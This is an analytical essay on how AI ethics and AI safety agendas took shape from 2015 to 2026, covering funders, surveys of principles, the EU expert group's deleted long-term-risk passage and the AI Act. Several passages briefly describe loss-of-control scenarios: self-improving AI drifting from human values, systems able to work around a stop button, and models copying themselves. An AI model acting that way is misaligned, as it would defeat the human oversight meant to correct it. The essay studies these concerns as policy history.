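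The money paid for 37 projects. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. Other grants went to Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University for making AI systems explain their decisions, Michael Webb of Stanford for studying AI's economic effects, and Heather Roff for studying human control of weapons. Oxford and Cambridge shared £1 million for technical and policy research (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). Fear of superintelligence had brought in money for several of the present-day problems it was supposed to crowd out, though the published summary of the grants shows none for work on discrimination.

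The largest fund for AI ethics followed two years later. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced $27 million for what became the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, promised $10 million each. The Knight Foundation promised $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each. Etulain and colleagues give the total as $26 million and do not list Pallotta among the donors, which accounts for the difference. By 2022 the Initiative had distributed $23.3 million to 39 recipients, including these:

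| Recipient | Grant | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | $8,314,773 | research, courses, advice to officials |
| MIT Media Lab | $6,167,663 | research, prototypes, training |
| AI Now Institute | $662,000 | 2017 symposium, methods for assessing public systems |
| ACLU of Massachusetts | $500,000 | campaign on face surveillance |
| Leverhulme Centre, Cambridge | $252,291 | making AI decisions interpretable |
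| Centre for the Governance of AI | $250,000 | surveys of experts and the public |
| FAT* | $166,714 | founding the conference |

The Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab together received 62 per cent of the money. AI Now and FAT*, which did more than most to define the field, received less than 4 per cent.

Neither the announcement nor the evaluation justifies the fund by contrasting it with robot takeover. Etulain and colleagues list the events around its creation in 2016: ProPublica's investigation, the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot, the founding of the Partnership on AI, and the misinformation that spread before the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election. The donors had recent news to react to, and much of their money funded work on misinformation, which the essays of 2016 had hardly mentioned. This is evidence that events shaped the funding of AI ethics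 at least as much as the essays did.

Open Philanthropy became the main donor to AI safety. It gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to a centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, and $30 million over three years to OpenAI in 2017. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers later counted references to killer robots in the news. That centre works on national security as well as safety, so the total for safety research depends on whether its grant is included.

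AI ethics also received company money. The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) lists $7.5 million from Facebook for an ethics centre in Munich and a $20 million programme on fairness that Amazon sponsored jointly with the US government's National Science Foundation. Nobody has published a full account of both sides' funding for these years, so it is unclear which received more.

The two agendas mostly had different funders. Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for safety, while Omidyar, Knight, Hewlett and the MacArthur Foundation, which supported AI Now's 2017 report, paid for ethics. Hoffman is the clearest exception, since he was also one of OpenAI's first backers. The Initiative also gave money to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Allan Dafoe directed at Bostrom's institute, but only about 1 per cent of its funds. This fits Krakovna's picture of two pies that barely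 overlap. No one has pointed to a grant that moved from one agenda to the other, though the donors to safety might still have given something to ethics if nobody had warned them about superintelligence.

### Counting the principles

Companies, governments and professional bodies also published so many lists of AI principles that scholars began to survey them. The best-known survey, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), found 84 documents by April 2019, 88 per cent of which had appeared after 2016. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. None of the 84 came from an African or South American country.

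Jobin and colleagues defined their subject broadly. Along with short lists from Google and IBM, they included three AI Now reports, the White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the House of Lords report and the European Union's ethics guidelines. They read each text, labelled its ethical content and sorted the labels into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half:

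| Principle | Documents, of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

Other surveys found much the same. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, compared 36 documents and found fairness and non-discrimination in every one. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which supported the field, also funded this project, one of the main studies of what the field agreed on. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) examined 22 guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in about 80 per cent. He noted that engineers can offer technical solutions to these problems. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a review of 200 documents, treats Jobin and colleagues' paper as one of the first of its kind.

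By this measure, the subjects Crawford and Calo wanted on the agenda were on it within three years. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities had no item on discrimination, while by 2019 four out of five documents mentioned fairness. But Jobin and colleagues found that some authors took fairness to mean removing bias from data, while others meant a right to appeal against decisions or a share in AI's benefits. Companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias.

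It is harder to establish how often the documents mention long-term risk. Jobin and colleagues have no category for superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. The harms they found were mainly discrimination, invasion of privacy and bodily injury, and more rarely harms such as a loss of skills or technology advancing faster than regulation. Fjeld and colleagues placed about a third of their documents in a category for long-term effects, but it includes any attention to a product's distant consequences, such as its effect on sustainable development. The surveys support the conclusion that existential risk was never a leading theme, but they can't establish what percentage of the documents mentioned it.

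The method of counting also hid some of the exceptions. Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents include OpenAI's 2018 charter, which is entirely about general AI, meaning machines that outperform people at most work. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building general AI first and to help it instead. The survey seems to reflect the charter under "beneficence", where it lists avoiding concentrations of power as one way of doing good. A reader of the survey would not learn that one of the documents was about general AI.

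Policymakers used the surveys as well. Two of the three authors, Ienca and Vayena (2020), wrote *AI Ethics Guidelines* for a committee on AI of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Officials who relied on the surveys were therefore less likely to look for a category that the surveys lacked.

### Asilomar and the IEEE

Two of the documents dealt with long-term risk at length. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers to Asilomar, where the sceptical AAAI panel had met eight years earlier, and asked them to vote on draft principles. It kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. Five concern research, 13 concern ethics and values, and the last five are headed "Longer-term Issues".

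Those five principles amount to a reply to the essayists. One is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of what AI will be able to do. Floridi's "utterly implausible" is such an assumption. Others call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. The last is that superintelligence should serve all humanity, not one state or organisation.

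The 13 principles on ethics and values cover privacy, shared prosperity, human control and an arms race in autonomous weapons. One requires that any automated system involved in a judicial decision give an explanation that a competent human authority can check, which would apply directly to the risk scores that ProPublica investigated. None mentions bias, fairness or discrimination, although a general requirement that AI be compatible with human dignity, rights and cultural diversity could be read to include non-discrimination. The institute must have known about the subject by January 2017, so the omission is harder to excuse than it was in 2015.

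The Asilomar AI Principles remained respectable despite mentioning superintelligence, and California's legislature endorsed all 23 of them in 2018. Politicians were apparently willing to endorse a text about existential risk as long as doing so did not commit them to specific action.

The IEEE, the world's largest association of engineers, addressed advanced AI in more detail but later backed away from the subject. It published a first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016 and a second a year later. Both had a chapter on the safety and benefits of general AI and superintelligence, written by a committee led by Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. The committee's advice would have suited an engineering manual for bridges or reactors. It warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that safety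 may be difficult to add to a powerful system afterwards. It recommended review boards for risky projects and research on safety well before anyone needed the results.

The first full edition, in March 2019, has chapters on well-being, personal data, law, policy and sustainable development, among other subjects, but none on superintelligence. The IEEE also left out the drafts' chapters on autonomous weapons and on mixed reality, which blends digital images with a person's surroundings. Embarrassment about science fiction cannot explain all three omissions, because diplomats were already negotiating about the weapons and companies were selling the headsets. A wish to avoid contested or immature chapters explains the omissions at least as well. Jobin and colleagues list both the second draft and the final edition, so their survey counts the project once with the superintelligence chapter and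 once without it.

### Ochigame's account

In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame argued in The Intercept that talk of "ethical AI" had served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and left in August 2019 after Ito apologised for his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

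Ochigame argued that a government can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that do little damage to profits, or restrict or ban a technology. Ochigame thought that companies would accept the first two and fight the third, and that research on making systems fair helped them do this. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville in Massachusetts banned their city governments from using facial recognition. Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

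Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI. California had passed a bill to replace cash bail with software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the state's judicial authorities. Ochigame and three colleagues, whose own research had led them to oppose the use of such software, objected that the draft treated its problems as technical ones that better data could solve. The final version added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame thought this concession was easy for the Partnership to make, because none of its big companies sold that kind of software. Ito privately agreed with the critics, writing that "they water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership.

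This first-hand testimony, supported by emails, is persuasive about the Partnership. Ochigame's larger claim, that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field, is less persuasive, because the fairness workshops began in 2014 and Friedman and Nissenbaum had written about biased computer systems in 1996. Ochigame's own article mentions an influential 2012 paper on fairness, though the paper's lead author, Cynthia Dwork, was then at Microsoft, where managers had encouraged the work because they wanted an advertising system free of regulatory trouble.

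The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative also fits Ochigame's argument less well than Ochigame allowed. Its first director had worked on AI policy at Google, and most of its money came from technology fortunes, including that of Omidyar, who also funds The Intercept. Yet it gave half a million dollars to the ACLU of Massachusetts, which campaigned against government use of face surveillance, and the evaluation by Etulain and colleagues lists a ban in Massachusetts among the results that recipients linked to their work. AI Now took money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind and still demanded an end to black box systems in public institutions. The Initiative's funders commissioned the evaluation, which relies heavily on recipients' own accounts. But the grants are a matter of record, and some recipients wanted the restrictions that the industry opposed.

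Company influence and the contrast with fiction would have affected the agenda in different ways. Ochigame's account helps to explain why work on facial recognition focused much more on making it accurate for everyone than on whether the police should have it. It does little to explain why ethics guidelines left out superintelligence, since Google-owned DeepMind employed safety researchers and had no obvious interest in excluding their subject.

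Some readers thought Ochigame had been too gentle. DataEthics' *Follow the Money* suggested saying that big technology companies buy academia, rather than that they manipulate it. Elettra Bietti had already taken a more cautious position in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020), drafted earlier that December. She accepted that companies use the language of ethics to fend off regulation, but objected to critics who therefore dismiss moral philosophy itself. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted Ochigame's article in *Economies of Virtue*, a collection on how money shapes AI ethics. They admitted that they too had noticed how "eminently fundable" the subject was, and disclosed that their own project began with 9,000 Australian dollars.

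The philosopher Daniela Tafani eventually applied the charge of science fiction to AI ethics itself. *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* argues that without general AI, both algorithmic fairness and efforts to give machines human values are "cargo cult ethics", an imitation of moral reasoning by systems incapable of it. In Tafani's view, technology companies use both to replace costly questions of structural injustice with science fiction, and law with self-regulation. Crawford had used killer robots to direct attention towards biased software, whereas Tafani treated the companies' efforts to fix that software as science fiction too.

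## The European Union's ethics guidelines, 2018 to 2019

When a list of AI principles leaves out superintelligence, outsiders can rarely tell whether its drafters rejected the subject or never considered it. The European Union's ethics guidelines are an exception. The published draft included a passage on long-term risks, the final version reduced it to a few lines and a footnote, and some of the drafters told journalists how that happened.

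The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. It asked the group for ethics guidelines for people who develop, deploy or use AI, and for policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and member states. Neither document would be legally binding, because expert groups cannot make law. The group had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them.

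The Commission chose 52 people from 28 countries. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, broke down the membership in slides for the European Parliament in March 2019: 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and ten from civil society. Only four were philosophers. The journalists Klöver and Fanta counted lobbying associations together with companies and found 26 members from industry, half the group, in *No red lines*, an article published in English by the research group AlgorithmWatch. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told them that this was too many and that the group had no academic expert on data protection. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to a lobbying association with its own seat, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

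Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who had coordinated the group for the Commission, defended this mixture in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smuha argued that companies belonged in the group because they would be the ones applying the guidelines, which were voluntary. The group also had to adopt its documents by consensus where possible, which Smuha thought kept any one set of interests from imposing its opinions on the rest. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but all 52 signed.

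Under a consensus rule, however, members can block a sentence much more easily than they can keep one in. Industry members could not force the others to accept a text, but they could hold out against a prohibition, as could two or three determined professors. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but the group had only nine months to finish and so had good reason to avoid one.

### From red lines to "critical concerns"

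According to Klöver and Fanta, the group first asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody should ever do with AI in Europe. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Bergmann's work on the list shows that industry was not united on the issue.

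A draft that leaked before publication still had a section on red lines, which the law firm Freshfields described as a non-exhaustive list of uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". On 18 December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, where the corresponding section was titled "Critical concerns raised by AI". In that section, the group admitted that its members did not agree on how far the listed uses raised concerns, and asked the public for advice.

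The new section was softer in both title and substance. The group wrote that automatic identification through face recognition raises strong concerns unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly justifies it. It remained firm on covert systems, insisting that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine. It wrote that large-scale official ratings of people's "moral personality" endanger freedom, "especially" when they are disproportionate or have no legitimate purpose, and it recommended that developers of more limited scoring schemes let people opt out. It supported the European Parliament's call for a common legal position on autonomous weapons, but added that such weapons can also reduce collateral damage, "e.g. saving selectively children".

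One red line remained elsewhere in the draft, in a passage on citizens' rights where the group wrote that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring. A few pages later, the group treated such scoring as acceptable or not depending on its purpose and proportionality.

### Consciousness, morality and self-improvement

The fifth item, after autonomous weapons, was "Potential longer-term concerns", which carried a separate warning that it had proved "highly controversial" among the members. The reasoning was that all current AI worked in a single domain and needed trained people to specify its targets, but that over a longer period one could identify dangers that were speculative and perhaps very improbable, yet might do very great harm. Europe should therefore keep these dangers in mind and spend money on reducing the uncertainty about them. This reasoning is close to the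 insurance argument in the 2015 research priorities. The proposal would not have banned anything or imposed a duty on any company.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence gave three examples and explained them in footnotes:

- **Artificial consciousness.** If machines could have experiences, their makers might create a great deal of suffering, and some machines might need rights. The group noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had openly declared the aim of building conscious machines.
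- **Artificial moral agents.** A machine that reached its own moral judgements and acted on them would make it harder to hold people responsible, and could threaten human self-determination.
- **Self-improving general AI.** A general AI might set off an intelligence explosion by designing its own successors without supervision. Even if the original designers had carefully built in human values, nothing would guarantee that the values survived every redesign.

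None of these is the plot of *The Terminator*. The first is mainly about harm to machines. Only the third resembles Bostrom's argument, with a different emphasis. Bostrom expected a capable machine to protect its goals from change, whereas the group feared that a machine might lose good goals over time. The two worries are compatible, since a machine can try to protect its goals and fail.

Putting all three examples in one sentence of the draft was probably a mistake, because it encouraged readers to accept or reject them together. Someone who thinks the idea of machine consciousness is confused may still want research on controlling general AI. Metzinger is best known for his work on consciousness, which may explain why that example came first.

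The group also weakened its case by appealing to "black swans", events so rare that nobody may ever have observed one. It said that scientists cannot compute the probability of such an event. If so, nobody can know that the probability is very low, or rule out any other imaginable catastrophe. Floridi had made this objection in 2015 with his remark about the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

Some of the safety community's concerns entered the draft without a warning. As part of human oversight, the group required that AI systems "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". An engineer could accept this requirement without any opinion about superintelligence. Yet it is nearly the same problem that Bostrom's institute had recommended for research to the White House in 2016, when it asked how to keep a system behaving as intended if people can check it only rarely.

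### Five hundred comments and a footnote

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). It didn't settle the disagreement. Smuha calls general AI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of a topic on which the comments conflicted, and the public was divided in much the same way as the group.

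The Center for Data Innovation (2019), which had asked the White House to dispel the myth of human extinction, objected to the draft's whole tone. It argued that European students would avoid careers in AI if people demonised its developers, and that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". The summary of CSER's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (2019) mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, although Cambridge's existential risk centre might have been expected to defend the passage on long-term concerns. The centre recommended learning from the cybersecurity community, exploring different degrees of openness in research and promoting a culture of responsibility, all of which companies could start on immediately.

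Members of the expert group argued about general AI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting, in March. Smuha reports that they widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but could not agree on whether these two counted as such risks.

The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists their seven requirements, which include human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, and fairness. The group moved the critical concerns from the first chapter to the end. It kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, which calls for regular assessments without specifying who should make them, and moved the examples to a footnote. In Klöver and Fanta's rendering, some members thought that strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence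 could be long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

The group removed the explanations of the three dangers and the advice to spend money on understanding them. Klöver and Fanta exaggerated when they wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", because the final version still mentioned that some experts were worried about superintelligence, but an official who read only that version would not learn why.

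### Who removed what

Metzinger and Pachl both blamed industry for the removal of the red lines. Metzinger said the many industry representatives had pressed to have the term removed from the entire document. Pachl singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, a lobbying association whose 65 large corporate members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. The accusation is plausible, since a ban on automated face recognition could have closed a market to technology companies, though it comes from people who lost the argument. The leaked draft also confirms that red lines had been included.

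The long-term passage had different opponents. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics specialist, and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Both were academics, although Floridi had recently wanted to join an ethics board at Google, according to the article. The article quotes neither of them and does not identify the member who described the threat. Dignum and Floridi both signed a final text that still included the concerns, so either they accepted a compromise or the threat was less absolute than the article suggests.

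Smuha supports the general picture, though she doesn't mention a threat or name the opponents. She writes that on the most controversial points, including general AI, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Smuha had a professional interest in defending the process, but Klöver and Fanta, who were much more critical of it, give a similar account on this point.

Dignum and Floridi did not control the text either. The draft had taken its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project whose main paper they had written with eleven others. The final guidelines have only four, because the group dropped "beneficence", the principle that AI should do good. Smuha lists both beneficence and general AI among the points that members disputed most.

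The red lines had already become concerns by mid-December, when the passage on long-term risks was still intact. The group cut that passage only in the following three months. Speculation therefore had not displaced the prohibitions on surveillance and weapons, as the distraction argument would suggest, and removing most of it did not bring them back. A ban on face recognition was also kept out of the guidelines without anyone needing to call the technology science fiction.

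### The case for leaving them out

Floridi probably had the reasons he gave in his essays of 2015 and 2016, but a member could have opposed the passage without sharing his view of general AI. The Commission already had plenty of abstract principles and wanted guidance that people could apply. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can check whether the program works equally well for men and women, but it can't do anything about the chance that machines will one day be conscious. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that commenters had generally welcomed the practical nature of the guidelines.

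The advice to fund research was meant for governments, so it also belonged in the separate recommendations on policy and investment that the group was about to make to them. The members were supposed to speak for the whole group, which was difficult on a subject where many of them thought the others were being unrealistic.

These arguments are reasonable, but the group applied them inconsistently. It kept autonomous weapons in the guidelines, although they are no more relevant to a hospital than conscious machines are. Smuha acknowledges that several laboratories in Europe and elsewhere were trying to build general AI, so some readers could have acted on the passage. The group also kept face recognition and citizen scoring in the main text, even though it had failed to agree about them too.

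Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the long-term scenarios were very unlikely, but he wanted to keep them because he thought a risk should not be ignored merely for being unlikely. This is a good reason for some research, given how little the draft asked for, but a weaker reason for including these three dangers, because it applies equally to other unlikely disasters. To justify choosing these three, Metzinger needed an argument about how general AI might lose human values. The draft had given one in a footnote, but the final version omitted it.

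Both sides relied on a view of AI that large language models soon made outdated. In the draft, the group described all existing systems as domain-specific and placed self-improving general AI in "the very distant future".

Accounts of the dispute draw comparisons with science fiction, but there is no evidence that these comparisons decided the outcome. Klöver and Fanta, who were sympathetic to Metzinger, described the long-term dangers as scenarios "known from science fiction". Smuha recalled a time when AI ethics was an obscure field for "sci-fi loving philosophers", and expected AI to change society more slowly and subtly than in the movies. The only reason given in the guidelines is that many members found the dangers unrealistic. They may have been thinking of films, or of the state of machine learning in 2019.

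### Ethics washing

Metzinger's wider complaint was about the guidelines' purpose. In his slides for the European Parliament, he defined "ethics washing" as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He told Klöver and Fanta that companies did this, and gave the institute Facebook was financing in Munich as an example. He thought governments sometimes did it too.

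He had some evidence from his own group, which had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta observed that the suspension suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter rules.

In a newspaper commentary, extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. He argued that trustworthy AI was "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. The group had tried to answer this objection in its revision by explaining that the term covered the people and organisations around a system as well as the system itself.

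Metzinger's remedy was to move the debate to universities. He proposed that an eighth of the investment go to a European ethics centre and an education network across the continent's universities. This would have benefited people in his own profession, so they too had an interest in how Europe spent its money on AI, though that doesn't make him wrong about the companies.

Olle Häggström agreed with most of the complaint. Late in the process, he had helped Metzinger prepare text that the group did not adopt. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quoted with approval Metzinger's view that the legal basis was excellent but that the real substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Metzinger and Häggström wanted both more attention to superintelligence and tighter control of the technology companies,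 whereas critics of those companies often saw talk of superintelligence as helping them avoid scrutiny.

Smuha thought it made little sense to accuse the group of ethics washing for producing non-binding guidelines, since the Commission had explicitly asked for them. The group had also repeated in the final text that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation. In June 2019, less than three months after publishing them, it recommended that the EU explore binding rules on the critical concerns. It also asked the EU to consider compulsory audits, records that make decisions traceable, and oversight before use for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

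Smuha's other quotations from the final guidelines also count against Metzinger's claim that the document contained no non-negotiable principles. The group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged the point about trade-offs in his slides. But he was right that the final guidelines no longer listed prohibited uses, and without that list each company had to decide whether its own product broke the rule.

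If anyone meant the guidelines to delay regulation, they gained little time. In 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI that proposed checking some systems before companies could sell them in Europe. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the group, called this the White Paper's strongest proposal. They objected that it covered only sectors the Commission considered high-risk, when a product might do unexpected harm in other sectors.

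Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, reached a conclusion between Metzinger's and Smuha's. They argued that "trustworthy AI" was useful to the Commission because it was vague enough for lawyers, ethicists and companies to unite behind it, and that industry's demands came first within this coalition. They still saw some value in the exercise, and treated the guidelines as a forerunner of the AI Act, the EU's later binding law.

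## What the early agendas left out

Few drafters have been as open about their reasons as some members of the EU's expert group were. For most of the subjects missing from the agendas of 2015 to 2020, anyone looking for the cause has to infer it from the documents and from what people said at the time. Three questions help to decide whether the contrast with fiction was responsible:

- Was the subject really absent, or only less prominent than its supporters wanted?
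- Do documents or participants give the contrast as the reason?
- What else could explain the omission?

People who avoid a subject for fear of looking foolish are unlikely to say so in writing, so the lack of a stated reason does not prove that the contrast with science fiction had no effect. One test is whether people without that fear left out the same subject. The researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 signed principles about superintelligence, so if their list also omits a subject, embarrassment about science fiction films is a poor explanation for the omission.

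| Subject | Really absent? | Contrast given as the reason? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Largely, until 2022 | No | A law built around intended use; few such models before 2020 |
| Loss of control | From most ethics guidelines, but not from research plans | Sometimes | Little to test; experts expected it to be remote |
| Military AI | From the EU's AI Act, but not from public debate | By some opponents of a ban | National sovereignty; military interests |
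| Machine consciousness | Almost everywhere | Rarely | No accepted test for it |
| Medium-term risks | In part | No | Hard to forecast; no community of their own |
| Labour behind AI, energy use, whether to build a system | From most guidelines | No | Company influence; a preference for technical fixes |

### General-purpose AI

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and set strict requirements for uses the Commission considered high-risk, such as hiring, lending and policing. Most other systems would face few obligations or none. The requirements for a system would depend on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its maker had in mind.

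Regulating AI by its intended purpose works well for a program that ranks job applicants, but a large language model has no single purpose. One customer may use it to rank applicants and another to write recipes. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare fitting these models into the law to putting a square peg into a round hole. A company that adapted a model for hiring would have had to meet the high-risk requirements itself, including those on training data, even though only the model's maker knew what that data was. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* describes the makers as "effectively exempted" from several requirements.

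The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act left out general-purpose AI, although OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 ten months earlier. Nobody involved seems to have given science fiction as the reason. A simpler explanation is that the Commission modelled the Act on EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer has to show that a lift or a medical device is safe for its intended use.

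Timing also mattered. ChatGPT came out after the EU's earlier draft and gave the exemption "greater visibility", Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said, according to NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*. She added that many kinds of general-purpose AI had existed before then, so timing can't explain everything. Lobbying may have prolonged the gap. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, Time magazine reported the following year.

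The contrast between today's ordinary software and the thinking machines in films may still have had an indirect effect. GPT-3 fit neither category. The EU's experts had written in 2018 that all existing AI was domain-specific, and officials who thought in those terms had little reason to look out for a model that could do hundreds of things moderately well. But safety researchers had made much the same division. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 priorities covered self-driving cars and general AI but nothing like a language model in between.

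The institute did ask the EU to close the gap fairly early, in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (August 2021). According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a summary on a Utrecht website about digital ethics, the paper's first recommendation was that the law should take account of the full and future risks of AI. The institute's evidence was that GPT-3 often produced sentences linking Muslims to shootings, bombs and murder. The institute had left discrimination off its own list in 2015, but now used it to argue for rules on general-purpose AI.

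In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) listed general-purpose systems first, ahead of manipulation and whistleblower protection. Two months later, its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) made recommendations on individual articles. The EU's governments were already working on the problem, and AlgorithmWatch noted that in December they agreed the Act should regulate general-purpose AI specifically.

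In April 2023, AI ethics researchers published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now led the work, with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and several others, and fifty-seven organisations and individuals signed in support. The brief called for the law to cover a broad category of AI rather than chatbots alone, to apply throughout a model's life, starting with development, and to stop developers from escaping liability with a standard legal disclaimer. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which supported the brief, said that companies should not be able to "shuffle off the responsibility" for how people use their systems.

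Later that month, 12 members of the European Parliament published an open letter asking for rules on powerful general-purpose AI. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) connects their letter to the researchers' appeal and to industry warnings that the technology might become "dangerously powerful".

The Future of Life Institute and the ethics researchers were concerned with different harms. In its position for the final negotiations, *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), the institute asked for a law that would also cover systems able to act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals, or to plan over long periods. AI Now was more concerned with harms that existing models had already caused and with who would answer for them. But anyone looking for discrimination or dangerous capabilities in a model has to be able to examine it, and its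 maker has to be responsible for what they find. The White House's 2016 argument holds up well here, since the two sides could support the same rule without agreeing about superintelligence.

The Act became law in 2024 with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, makers of these models have had to document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reported that the first formal requests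 were sent on 24 August 2026.

Meanwhile the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the new dates as December 2027 for independent systems and August 2028 for those built into products that other laws already regulate. In December 2026 the Commission can demand documents from the makers of language models, which the 2021 proposal left out, but the requirements that the AI ethics community fought for, such as those for programs that rank job applicants, do not yet apply.

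The delay has more ordinary causes than the distraction argument would suggest. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact for supervising the market. A regulator with enough staff could enforce both sets of rules.

### Loss of control

The early agendas did cover one kind of control. The 2021 proposal required that people supervising a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, for instance with a stop button. This helps a nurse with a faulty diagnostic program, but it does not address a system capable enough to work around the button, the kind that worried Bostrom and Russell.

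That problem was never wholly absent, since the White House had recommended research on it in 2016 and the Asilomar principles covered it. It was missing mainly from the ethics guidelines, including the EU's, which gave it only a few lines and a footnote. The evidence that the contrast played a part is also stronger here than for general-purpose AI. AAAI warned the White House against "dystopian futures", and the Niskanen Center wanted officials to leave doomsday to novelists.

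Drafters could have had good reasons, unrelated to science fiction, to leave out the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Researchers had little to test, hospitals and banks could do nothing about the problem, and many experts expected it to be decades away. Some who dismissed the fiction still wanted the subject studied, and AAAI itself supported research on it.

The EU has since put loss of control back on its agenda. The preamble to the final AI Act mentions models that depart from human intentions or copy themselves. The 2025 code of practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, lists loss of control among the risks that makers of the most capable models should assess.

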